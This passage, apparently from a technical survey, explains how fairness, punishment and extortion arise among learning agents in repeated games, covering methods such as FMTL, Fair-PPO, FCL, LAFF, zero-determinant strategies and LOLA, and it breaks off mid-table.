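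The students' behaviour is hard to explain by selfish learning, but FMTL isn't the only other possible explanation. The generous program opened by cooperating and the extortionate one by defecting, so students who repaid kindness and meanness, as in Rabin's theory, might have behaved in much the same way. Each of these two groups had only 16 students. The difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing a computer, which is consistent with both explanations.

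### Neural networks in larger games

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) applied Fehr and Schmidt's idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards. Each agent lost some reward when it was earning less than the others (disadvantageous inequity) or more than them (advantageous inequity). This penalty depended on a smoothed record of recent rewards, so a single lucky step had little effect.

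The experiments used two games. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy agents can destroy the supply. Aversion to being ahead helped in Cleanup because it gave agents a reason to do some of the cleaning if they had been eating while others worked. Aversion to being behind helped in Harvest because agents could fine one another, and those that disliked falling behind fined the greedy ones, which made restraint more worthwhile. An agent that dislikes being behind can close the gap by hurting the leader, so it matters a great deal whether the leader learns anything from the punishment.

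Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, use *proportional fairness* instead. An agent with payoff R₁, playing against one with payoff R₂, maximises

log R₁ + α × log R₂,

where α is now the agent's degree of altruism, from 0 to 1. Logarithms make proportional changes count equally, so raising someone's payoff from 10 to 11 is worth as much as raising it from 100 to 110. Help for the worse-off agent therefore counts for more. When α = 1, both agents maximise the product of their payoffs, which is the Nash bargaining solution with disagreement payoffs of zero.

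Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting alone and S the payoff for cooperating alone. If T is greater than R, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round when

α ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S).

An α of at most 1 is enough if T × S is no greater than R². With T = 5, R = 4 and S = 1, the threshold is about 0.16. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the threshold, but adding 9 to every payoff raises it to about 0.28, even though the players' choices and their gains from each choice stay the same. The designer's decision about what counts as zero therefore affects how altruistic the agents must be. Xu and colleagues also restrict their analysis to games in which mutual cooperation beats taking turns, so the conditions don't cover Game A or the version of Chicken used earlier.

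For longer games, they replace the payoffs with each agent's expected discounted rewards. They tested this in Cleanup with seven agents, each with its own neural networks. When all the agents maximised the sum of logarithms, they ended up collecting a total of about 120 apples per episode, in fairly equal shares. When all of them maximised the plain sum of rewards, they collected only about 40. Two agents collected all of those apples, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was close to 0.8.

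Surprisingly, the agents trained to maximise the total got a third as much of it as the fair agents. They could have reached any outcome the fair agents did, so the problem must lie in how they learned. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples gets a signal that depends little on its own actions. The logarithms weaken this effect by scaling down the rewards of other agents that are already doing well.

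A moderate amount of altruism worked better than complete altruism. With the more stable of the two learning algorithms, the agents collected the most apples at α = 0.7. They collected the fewest at α = 1, where the shares were also the most unequal. These results come from one game, with short episodes and too few agents to make apples scarce. Xu and colleagues say stronger algorithms might improve the results for the plain sum, and they have no proof that their own method converges to an equilibrium.

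Fairness can also mean equal treatment of groups rather than equality between individual players. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for groups such as agents that move at normal speed and agents with impaired movement. Its method, Fair-PPO, adds a penalty to a standard learning algorithm. In its simplest form, the penalty grows with the differences between the groups' average past rewards and between their average expected future rewards. In a berry-harvesting game and a hospital simulation, Fair-PPO reduced the disparities between groups, with some loss of efficiency. A penalty on averages can still miss inequality within a group. If one group's two members get 10 and 0 and the other's get 5 each, the difference in average past rewards is zero.

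In *Generalized Nash Equilibrium-Seeking Fairness in Multiagent Healthcare Automation*, Ekpo, Argawal and colleagues (2025) object that penalties like these encourage fairness without guaranteeing it. Their method, Fair-GNE, makes fairness a constraint that all the agents share, and automatically increases the penalty for violating it until the agents comply. GNE stands for generalised Nash equilibrium, in which each player's permitted choices depend on what the others do.

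Jain's index, (Σw)² / (n × Σw²), measures how evenly agents share work, where w is each agent's workload and n is the number of agents. In a simulation of three healthcare workers resuscitating a patient, Fair-GNE reached 0.89, against 0.33 for methods with a fixed penalty. With three agents, 0.33 is the lowest possible value and means one agent does everything. The team completed its task 86 per cent of the time. But all three agents receive the same reward, so Fair-GNE divides work within a team without having to settle a conflict of interest like the one in Game A.

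### Was the fairness simply written in?

If a designer rewards learners for fairness, their fair play may be weak evidence that players with their own interests would become fair. This objection is strongest for Fair-PPO and Fair-GNE, which reduce a particular measure of unfairness and then report that it fell. Their results mainly show that the optimisation works, which is useful to an engineer.

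McAvoy and colleagues acknowledge that fair results may be unsurprising when both learners value fairness and efficiency. More interestingly, they find that one such learner is often enough to produce fair results with a selfish partner. The selfish partner isn't rewarded for fairness, but it eventually cooperates because doing so increases its own payoff.

Rewarding fairness alone also isn't enough. In the donation game, a learner rewarded only for narrowing the payoff gap reached equal payoffs with a selfish partner, but often with a lot of defection. A learner rewarded only for the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and the selfish learner exploited it. A learner rewarded for both fairness and its own payoff did about as badly as a selfish one. Good outcomes required both of FMTL's objectives, a smaller payoff gap and a higher total.

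The strongest reply to the objection is that the fairness objective helps learners find a good equilibrium, and self-interest can then keep them there after the learning is over. In all the examples McAvoy and colleagues studied, the payoffs that two FMTL learners reach are also among the equilibrium payoffs that the folk theorem allows for two selfish players. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with inequity aversion, by contrast, a player whose β fell to zero would defect at once.

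### Is it worth building one alone?

If everyone else uses selfish learners in the donation game, a designer who also builds one can expect a long-run payoff of about 0.06 a round, because few pairs of selfish learners ever cooperate. Building an FMTL learner instead raises the expected payoff to about 1 a round. The selfish partner does at least as well as the FMTL learner in every game that McAvoy and colleagues tested, but that doesn't matter to a designer who cares only about their own payoff.

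The same comparison explains what happens when learning rules compete. McAvoy and colleagues model a large population in which players meet at random and the rules that earn more on average spread. If players judge a rule after fewer than about 20 learning steps in the donation game, selfish learning takes over, because the FMTL learner's early sacrifices haven't yet brought a benefit. After about 60 steps, FMTL takes over even if only one player in a thousand starts with it. A selfish learner never earns less than its FMTL partner, but selfish learning dies out because selfish learners do so badly against each other. If players interact only with their neighbours in a regular network, FMTL may need even less time to win, since its users meet each other more often.

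With enough learning steps, FMTL also wins in the other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in both Stag Hunts, and in Chicken when mutual C is best. It gains no real advantage in Battle of the Sexes or in Chicken when turn-taking is best. In Battle of the Sexes, two selfish learners settle on payoffs of 3 and 2, and chance decides which one gets 3. The average is 2.5, the same as each would get by taking turns. Competition in this model rewards learners for avoiding waste, and fairness spreads only where it helps them avoid it. A designer whose users will play many such games has no financial reason to prefer the fair learner, though a user playing only one long game might pay to avoid the risk of getting 2 forever.

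Some of FMTL's advantage may come from tuning. McAvoy and colleagues usually chose σ for each game by testing which value earned the FMTL learner the most against a selfish one. But they report similar, though not always optimal, results with σ = 0.25 in all of their main examples, so tuning probably isn't the main reason for FMTL's success. The choice of opponent matters more, because their selfish learner changes its strategy in small steps and always responds to better incentives, which makes it unusually easy to teach.

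A selfish learner is also easy to exploit. McAvoy and colleagues describe another rule for the donation game, under which a learner tries to raise the total payoff only while its own payoff is at least twice the other player's. Against a selfish learner, a learner using this rule averaged 1.18 a round, while its partner averaged 0.59. A designer who expected to meet only selfish learners would earn more from this rule than from FMTL. But two learners using it could never both meet its condition with positive payoffs, since each would need at least twice as much as the other.

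The fairness objective can also make a lone agent too generous. In a single round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1, an agent with α = 0.5 maximizes Xu and colleagues' utility by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. When α is above about 0.76, it maximizes that utility by cooperating even with a defector, who then gets 5 every round while the agent gets 1. Xu and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same objective, so their experiments don't show how such an agent would do among selfish ones.

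Economists have another argument for building a fair-minded player. If others can see that a player will sacrifice money for fairness, they may treat it better, and it can gain more than it gives up. Many models of how social preferences evolve rely on this effect and assume, sometimes without saying so, that players can see one another's preferences. FMTL doesn't need that assumption, because the partner only has to learn which changes in its own play raise its reward. But this teaching takes time, so a designer whose learner will meet each opponent only briefly would make the sacrifice without getting the benefit.

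## Can a fair learner avoid being exploited?

A fair-minded learner can teach a selfish partner to cooperate only if the partner keeps adjusting its play, and some opponents never do. In Chicken, if a bully goes straight in every round, the other driver must swerve or crash, so an algorithm that learns from its payoffs ends up swerving. The bully then gets 1 a round and the learner gets 0.25, although each could average 0.625 by taking turns.

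In Chicken, swerving is the right response to a bully, an opponent that always goes straight. But anyone who expects this response has a reason to use a bully. To avoid exploitation, a designer has to consider how their algorithm affects which algorithms other people choose.

### Why the usual tests miss it

Self-play doesn't test whether a fair algorithm can be exploited, because its opponent is a copy that also plays fairly. Two algorithms may both take turns perfectly with their own copies, even though only one of them would give in to a bully.

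Other common tests also fail to detect this exploitation. The exploited driver gets its security value, so it meets the safety criterion. It also has no external regret, because no other action would have earned more against an opponent that always goes straight. Accounting for the opponent's reactions doesn't change this, since a committed bully doesn't react. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows more generally that two algorithms can keep their regret guarantees against every opponent and still reach any of a range of payoffs when they play each other.

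S++ reaches efficient outcomes in self-play by lowering its aspiration, but a bully can exploit this. Against a bully in Chicken, its aspiration falls until an expert that swerves becomes acceptable. That expert earns a steady 0.25, so S++ keeps using it. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* attributes this weakness to S++'s follower component, which rewards opponents for insisting on unfair bargains.

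### Learning equilibrium

In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. Two algorithms form a *learning equilibrium* if neither designer could raise their own player's long-run average payoff by switching to another algorithm while the other designer keeps theirs. This must hold for every stage game with the given actions and range of payoffs, because the designers choose before they know which game their algorithms will play.

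Earlier research mostly examined whether learners reach an equilibrium of the stage game, as a bully and a swerving learner do. Learning equilibrium also includes the designer's option to enter a different algorithm.

Suppose users in Chicken can choose among three algorithms: an adaptive learner, an enforcer and a bully. The adaptive learner takes turns with its copy but swerves against a bully. The enforcer keeps to the turn-taking schedule whatever the other driver does, so it crashes with a bully in half the rounds. The table gives the row user's average payoff first.

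| | Adaptive learner | Bully | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive learner | 0.625, 0.625 | 0.25, 1 | 0.625, 0.625 |
| Bully | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.125 |
| Enforcer | 0.625, 0.625 | 0.125, 0.5 | 0.625, 0.625 |

Two adaptive learners are not in equilibrium, because either user would gain 0.375 a round by switching to a bully. Two enforcers are in equilibrium, because a bully gets only 0.5 against an enforcer. A bully and an adaptive learner are also in equilibrium, because the exploited user would do even worse by switching to either alternative. So learning equilibrium rules out fair play that one side could profitably abandon, but play in equilibrium can still be unfair.

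Brafman and Tennenholtz's own construction has the same limitation. Their two algorithms first try every joint action once, in a fixed order. They then compute an equilibrium of the stage game, using a shared rule to choose one if there are several, and play it from then on. If one player departs from this procedure, the other punishes it. The algorithms can use any stage-game equilibrium, so in Game A the players would get 0.3 each.

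The hard part is punishing a player who deviates before the payoffs are known. The punisher assumes that the deviator gets the lowest possible payoff from every joint action the players haven't tried, and plays whatever would hurt the deviator most on that assumption. If the assumption is wrong about a joint action, the punisher finds out when that joint action is played. There are a limited number of joint actions, so the deviator soon stops gaining.

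A second version maximises the total payoff and lets the players pay each other. In Game A, they would play (C,D) in every round, and player 2 would pay player 1 half of their combined gain over the security values, or 0.65. That would leave player 1 with 0.75 and player 2 with 1.15, whereas a payment of 0.85 would give them 0.95 each.

Both versions require each player to see the other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show why with the following game.

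| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Row: down | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In the game above, the column player always does better with left, so the only equilibrium gives payoffs of (6, 9). In a second game, the row player's payoffs are the same, but the column player always does better with right, so the only equilibrium is in the bottom right cell. A row player who can't see the column player's payoffs can't tell the two games apart. The column player can therefore play the first game as though it were the second, which gives it 10 instead of 9 and leaves the row player with 1 instead of 6. The column player exploits the row player by misrepresenting what it wants, and punishment doesn't help because the row player never learns that anything is wrong.

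### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Trying every joint action in turn is impractical when each round is a long series of moves. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, designed an algorithm, FCL, that learns to cooperate and to punish while it plays. It uses Q-learning and keeps three sets of estimates:

- *Cooperation.* One table estimates the highest total the players can earn together.
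- *Defection.* One table per player estimates the most that player could get by defecting while the others cooperate.
- *Retaliation.* One table per player estimates the most that player could get while the others try to hold its payoff down.

With two players, each copy keeps five tables. The copies follow the plan with the highest total payoff and swap roles each round. In a symmetric game, swapping gives every player the same average payoff. Giving the worst-off player more would require a higher total, and the total is already at its maximum, so the result is the egalitarian solution.

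If a player defects, the others retaliate for K rounds, where

K = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r), rounded up.

V_c is the defector's average payoff from cooperating, V_d is its payoff from defecting, and V_r is the most it can get during retaliation. In Jacq and colleagues' version of Chicken, each driver gets 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If they crash, both get 0. The formula gives (3 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 1 round of retaliation. But a driver who defects and then swerves during that round averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as if it had cooperated. This tie may explain why adding one more round made FCL much more robust against selfish learners, as Jacq and colleagues found.

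Learners also have to explore, and a random move can look like a defection. FCL's copies share a random seed, so each can identify the others' exploratory moves and avoid punishing them. FCL may retaliate against an opponent that doesn't share the seed, even when that opponent is only exploring.

Jacq and colleagues prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium in repeated symmetric games. They also tested it in four small matrix games and four grid games against Q-learning and a policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its action probabilities directly. Neither learner earned more against FCL than a copy of FCL did. In a three-player cake-sharing game, a lone robber gets 0.5 and equal sharers get a third each. A Q-learner playing this game with two copies of FCL learned to share.

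These results depend heavily on symmetry, which makes role-swapping fair and ensures that retaliation can't leave a player better off than cooperation. If the players' positions were unequal, FCL would need another way to choose a fair plan. The proof also assumes that only one player deviates at a time, so it doesn't cover two players who collude against a third.

### Detecting a deviation

An opponent's strategy changes as it learns, so some algorithms can't tell directly whether it is cooperating. Clifton and Riché study this problem in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a working draft from 2020. In their setup, the people or organisations that deploy learning agents (the "principals") agree on a welfare function, which scores each pair of payoffs. The agents learn to maximise this function and punish any agent that doesn't.

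Clifton and Riché prove that, under certain conditions, the agreed algorithm gives a learning equilibrium if each agent can check whether the other is following it. The algorithm divides time into blocks. After a block without defections, an agent spends part of the next block improving its cooperative strategy and the rest using it. After a block with a defection, it does the same with a punishment strategy for one block, then tries cooperation again.

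Without such a check, the agents have to judge each other from behaviour. Clifton and Riché's algorithm for this case, L-TFT ("learning tit-for-tat"), tests whether the opponent's recent moves are consistent with learning to maximise welfare. If that explanation fits the moves significantly worse than the best-fitting strategy does, L-TFT punishes the opponent.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of L-TFT learned to cooperate, while L-TFT and a selfish learner ended up defecting against each other. The result was similar in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and get 1 for picking up any coin, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Two copies of L-TFT learned to take only their own coins. Against L-TFT, the selfish learner earned less than it would have against a copy of itself, but it still didn't learn to cooperate, and L-TFT's own payoffs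 were also very low.

The test can also lead the learner to punish innocent opponents. In the Coin Game, for example, it may punish an opponent for taking an equally good but unexpected path to its own coin. Clifton and Riché kept the strategies fairly random to avoid this, and they say the experiments needed quite a bit of tuning.

They leave the choice of welfare function to the principals and use the sum of payoffs in their experiments. That works in symmetric games, but in Game A the outcome with the largest sum gives player 1 only 0.1, and no threat can hold player 1 to it. Riché and Clifton add in *Towards cooperation in learning games* that there are generally many learning equilibria, so principals who choose separately may end up with a poor outcome.

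### LAFF

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) to deter bullies without giving up the advantages of adapting. No algorithm can adapt well to everyone. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, argue that this is true even when the aim is only to cooperate with partners who adapt. LAFF therefore aims to do well against three classes of opponent:

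- *Bounded-memory opponents* follow a fixed rule based on the last few rounds. LAFF should earn as much as the best response would.
- *Followers* learn a best response once the other player's strategy stops changing. Some accept any enforceable deal, and LAFF should get the best such deal for itself. Others accept nothing less than their egalitarian payoff, and LAFF should get its own egalitarian payoff.
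- *Adversarial opponents* may do anything. LAFF should get its security value.

LAFF switches between four experts. One, the Bully Leader, enforces the deal that is best for LAFF. Another, the Egalitarian Leader, enforces the egalitarian solution or the closest deal it can. Both use the shortest punishment that makes deviating unprofitable.

The Conditional Follower uses Q-learning to find a best response. If its payoffs stay below a fairness threshold by more than learning errors could explain, it starts playing like the Egalitarian Leader. The Conditional Maximin expert plays LAFF's safest strategy but switches to egalitarian play if the opponent is earning more than its egalitarian payoff.

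LAFF tries the experts in order, starting with the one that has the most ambitious target. It moves to the next expert when its average payoff is clearly below the current target.

| Step | Expert | Target | Target in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | Best enforceable deal for LAFF | 1 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | Best enforceable deal for LAFF | 1 |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | Egalitarian payoff | 0.625 |
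| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | Egalitarian payoff | 0.625 |
| 5 | Conditional Follower | Security value | 0.25 |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | None (last step) | – |

Suppose LAFF meets a bully that always goes straight in Chicken, and the fairness threshold is 0.625. LAFF's Conditional Follower can earn at most 0.25, so LAFF soon switches to taking turns, which earns 0.125. Its Bully Leader then crashes every time, and none of the next three steps reaches its target either. In the last step, LAFF swerves, detects that the bully is getting 1, and returns to taking turns for the rest of the game, which holds the bully to an average of 0.5.

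Turn-taking in Chicken needs no separate punishment, so the Egalitarian Leader keeps to the schedule. If the bully starts taking turns, each driver gets 0.625.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove two guarantees, each of which holds with high probability.

- *LAFF adapts.* After T rounds, its total shortfall from the relevant benchmark is at most of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average shortfall vanishes. This covers both kinds of follower. It covers bounded-memory opponents only if LAFF's best response to them reaches the fairness threshold, and adversarial opponents only if they don't do too well against LAFF's safest strategy.
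- *Exploiters don't profit.* Suppose a bounded-memory opponent keeps LAFF's best response clearly below the threshold, and would earn more than its egalitarian payoff if LAFF played safe. Measured against any target above its egalitarian payoff, the opponent's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It therefore can't sustain an average above that payoff. This guarantee requires an enforceable egalitarian solution.

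The exceptions in the adaptation guarantee are necessary, because an algorithm can't deter a bully and also play a best response to it.

The guarantees show that a fixed bully isn't a profitable response to LAFF. Some more complicated algorithm might be, so the guarantees don't prove that LAFF is in learning equilibrium with itself. DiGiovanni and Tewari looked for such an algorithm in a tournament.

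### The tournament

LAFF and seven other algorithms played each other in 11 games, five of them symmetric, with 200,000 rounds per game and 50 trials. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows how each algorithm did against a copy of itself, and against an opponent whose user picked whichever of the eight algorithms earned the most against it. Manipulator first tries to lead its opponent to Manipulator's own best outcome, and falls back on learning if that fails. FTFT is a forgiving version of tit-for-tat.

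| Algorithm | Self-play (players 1 and 2) | As player 1, against the opponent's best choice | As player 2, against the opponent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| LAFF | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| S++ | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Q-learning | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Fictitious play | 0.68, 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Manipulator | 0.76, 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
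| M-Qubed | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| FTFT | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Q-learning had the highest total in self-play, but it was also the easiest algorithm to exploit. When Bully played it as player 1, Bully averaged 0.91 and Q-learning averaged 0.63. S++ also did worse against Bully. As player 2, it averaged 0.61 against Bully, compared with 0.76 against a copy of itself.

LAFF's self-play total was average, but none of the eight algorithms scored higher against LAFF than LAFF itself did, so two copies of LAFF were in equilibrium among these algorithms. Bully averaged only 0.61 against LAFF in either position.

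The margin was small, though. Against LAFF, M-Qubed averaged 0.76 as player 1 and 0.72 as player 2, while a copy of LAFF averaged 0.77 and 0.74. A slightly better algorithm might have outscored the copy and upset the equilibrium.

Bully and Q-learning also formed an equilibrium. With Bully as player 1, the pair's total was 1.54, slightly more than the 1.51 for two copies of LAFF. The case for the LAFF pair is that it's easier to coordinate on, because the users don't have to decide which of them will play Bully. If both choose Bully, they average less than 0.5 each.

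DiGiovanni and Tewari also simulated a population in which the more successful algorithms spread, and on average LAFF took over completely. They measured an algorithm's success by its average payoff as player 1 or as player 2, whichever was lower. This measure suits a cautious user who doesn't know which position they will be in, but it also favours algorithms that treat both positions alike.

LAFF didn't always perform as the theory predicts. In three games, its shortfall against Q-learning and FTFT kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that its tests for changing experts were poorly tuned for these games, or that 200,000 rounds weren't enough.

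### What deterrence costs

Punishing a bully that won't change lowers a learner's own payoff. As player 1 against Bully, LAFF averaged 0.55, while Q-learning averaged 0.68 by giving in. As player 2, LAFF averaged 0.49 and Q-learning 0.63.

Punishment is worthwhile only if it changes what opponents do or which algorithms their designers choose. Suppose an enforcer in Chicken meets users who would all bully an adaptive learner. Some of them know that the enforcer won't give in, so they take turns instead. The enforcer gets 0.625 from these users and 0.125 from the rest, while an adaptive learner would get 0.25 from everyone. Enforcing therefore does better than adapting if more than a quarter of the users take turns. If the enforcer punished by always going straight, it would get nothing from the rest, and more than 40 per cent would have to take turns.

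A secret policy of punishment therefore achieves little against fixed opponents. Publishing the algorithm helps only if other designers read it before they commit to their own. If a bully's designer publicly commits first, the other designer faces the original choice between 0.25 and a crash.

LAFF also needs more information than many learners have. Both players must know the full payoff table, since LAFF can't otherwise determine whether an offer is unfair. They must also see the same public random signal. UCRG can learn the payoffs but doesn't punish. FCL can learn the payoffs and punish, but only in symmetric games.

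Longer punishments make threats stronger, but they may also make learning much slower. To punish for K rounds, LAFF has to remember K rounds of actions and signals, and its Q-learning treats each possible memory as a separate situation. With two actions per player, one round of memory gives 64 situations and three rounds give 16,384.

LAFF also punishes some opponents to no purpose. It punishes opponents who leave it with too little even if they gain nothing by doing so, and it can punish an opponent who merely has a different idea of fairness. Temporary faults are another risk. In *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) propose a stricter standard that requires the algorithms to recover after any finite period in which players fail to follow them.

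### LAFF is also a bully

LAFF attempts a bullying strategy before it offers an equal deal. Against Q-learning, it averaged 0.90 as player 1, while the learner averaged 0.66. Bully's results were almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.63. In Game A, with one round of memory, LAFF's Bully Leader strategy would target about 1.23 for player 1 and 0.6 for player 2, whereas the egalitarian solution gives each about 0.93.

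According to *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022), a follower facing an optimal leader always gets at least its equilibrium payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in some other games it can get arbitrarily less than it would in a single round.

LAFF shares equally only with opponents who would refuse anything less. That is hard to reconcile with fairness as a principle about how to treat others, but it is consistent with fairness as a standard for self-play, which applies only to how an algorithm treats a copy of itself. DiGiovanni and Tewari present the Bully Leader as part of adapting well, since the user gains from it.

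An algorithm that bullies followers may also help to keep bullies away. In the table of three algorithms for Chicken, an adaptive learner does exactly as well against an enforcer as another enforcer does. Users therefore have no reason to prefer enforcers, and adaptive learners could gradually become common. Once they make up more than a quarter of a population that otherwise consists of enforcers, a bully earns more than 0.625 on average and can spread. Enforcers give up some of their own payoff to punish bullies, and adaptive learners benefit without doing the same. LAFF removes this advantage, because Q-learning averages 0.71 against it as player 1, while a copy of LAFF averages 0.77.

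But a much milder penalty on followers than LAFF's would still protect fair players from bullies. An enforcer that went straight in 55 per cent of rounds against adaptive learners would leave them with about 0.59, less than the 0.625 they could get by becoming enforcers.

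## Do agents that shape each other's learning end up fair or extortionate?

A bully in Chicken forces its opponent to give in or crash. A subtler strategy, which game theorists call extortion, makes cooperation worthwhile for the opponent but keeps most of the gains. Some learning algorithms learn to extort without being programmed to, and the same algorithms often cooperate fully with copies of themselves.

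### Fixing the relation between two payoffs

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies *zero-determinant*, after a step in the derivation. The player using one needs to remember only the previous round. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, write the relation as απ₁ + βπ₂ + γ = 0, where π₁ and π₂ are the average payoffs and the player enforcing the relation chooses α, β and γ, within limits.

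For example, in the donation game from earlier, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2 points. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 5/7 after player 2 cooperates, and never after player 2 defects. If player 2 cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, player 1 cooperates in 5y/7 of them. Player 1 then averages 2y − 5y/7 = 9y/7 points per round, and player 2 averages 10y/7 − y = 3y/7. Player 1 therefore gets three times as much as player 2, however player 2 plays.

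Player 2 can refuse to cooperate, but then both get nothing. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round, which yields 0.43 for player 2 and 1.29 for player 1.

A generous strategy reverses this. Suppose player 1 always cooperates after player 2 cooperates, and cooperates with probability 2/7 after player 2 defects. Player 1 then always falls short of the cooperative payoff of 1 by three times as much as player 2 does. Tit-for-tat lies between the two strategies and enforces equal payoffs. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

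| Player 1's strategy | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | If player 2 always cooperates | If player 2 always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 5/7 | 0 | 1.29, 0.43 | 0, 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Generous | 1 | 2/7 | 1, 1 | −0.29, 0.57 |

Against all three strategies, a selfish player 2 does best by cooperating. But two extortioners can't each get three times as much as the other unless both get 0, so their cooperation dies out. An extortioner also gets 0 against tit-for-tat. Against the generous strategy, it gets 0.75 and its partner gets 0.25.

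### Equality takes the longest game

These relations hold for long-run averages. If the game might end after any round, the player can enforce fewer of them, and equality is the hardest to enforce.

To claim a fixed multiple of player 2's payoff, player 1 must never cooperate with a player who always defects, so it has to defect in the first round and then make up for this by cooperating often enough later. In the donation game, player 1 can extort three times player 2's payoff only if the game continues after each round with a probability of at least 5/7. Claiming one and a half times player 2's payoff requires a probability of at least 0.875, and exact equality requires a game that never ends. Tit-for-tat, for example, does not equalize payoffs if the game continues with probability 0.9. A player who always defects against it gets 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, a weighted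 average of 0.2, while the tit-for-tat player averages −0.1.

Dimou and McAvoy generalise zero-determinant strategies to *expectation-enforcing* strategies. These can hold the expected value of any function of the two players' actions at zero, including functions that don't correspond to a linear relation between payoffs. Such a constraint can confine the payoffs to a region instead of a line.

A longer memory provably gives a player no additional control. Anything a player can enforce with a strategy of any complexity, it can also enforce with one that depends only on the opponent's last action and the probabilities the player itself used in the last round. In polynomial time, a computer can both check whether a relation is enforceable and find the shortest expected game that allows it.

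### LOLA

An *opponent-shaping* learner finds its strategy by accounting for how its own behaviour changes what the other player learns, whereas a zero-determinant player works out its strategy in advance.

The first well-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two strategies, such as the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, and let V₁ and V₂ be the expected payoffs. A *naive* learner treats the other player as fixed and changes its own numbers in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. LOLA assumes that the other player is naive and is about to take such a step, and maximises its own payoff after that step. This gives the update

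θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, δ is LOLA's step size, and η is the step size it assumes for the other player. The first added term is the ordinary selfish update. The second multiplies how much LOLA gains when the other player's strategy changes by how much LOLA can influence that change.

In the donation game, suppose LOLA cooperates with probability p after cooperation and never after defection, and the other player cooperates with probability y. The payoffs are (2 − p)y for LOLA and (2p − 1)y for the other player. The selfish term is proportional to −y, because LOLA gets a higher payoff by reciprocating less. The shaping term is proportional to 2η(2 − p), because reciprocating more teaches the other player to cooperate.

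When the other player rarely cooperates, the shaping term dominates and LOLA becomes more reciprocal. The selfish term is strongest when the other player always cooperates. With η = 0.4, the two terms balance at p = 0.75, where LOLA gets 1.25 and the other player gets 0.5. In this simplified case, LOLA gives back enough for a naive learner to continue cooperating and keeps the rest of the gains.

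Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the same Prisoner's Dilemma with 2 subtracted from every payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma results below have the 2 added back. In 50 runs of self-play, LOLA matched tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged 0.94, while two naive learners averaged 0.02. When the learners had to estimate the rates of change from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to 0.83.

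In a separate comparison, two copies of LOLA got 0.96 each. Against a naive learner, LOLA got 0.72 and the naive learner got 0.46, which is still far better than the naive learner would have done against another naive learner.

LOLA's self-play results in the Prisoner's Dilemma are reasonably good evidence of an equal outcome, because high average payoffs limit inequality within runs. One player can get more than 1 only if the other falls below 1 by at least twice as much, so when both copies average 0.96, the average gap between them can't exceed 0.24. Equal averages alone would be weak evidence, since the game is symmetric.

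### Model-free opponent shaping

LOLA accounts for only one learning step ahead, and it requires access to the other player's strategy and learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which learns by trial and error instead. M-FOS repeatedly chooses a strategy for a whole repeated game, after which the opponent updates its own strategy. It learns to maximise its total payoff over 100 such updates.

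The table gives Lu and colleagues' results for both methods. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. The Coin Game has the same rewards as in Clifton and Riché's experiments.

| Game and method | Against a copy (each) | Against a naive learner: shaper | Against a naive learner: naive learner | Two naive learners (each) |
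|---|---|---|---|---|
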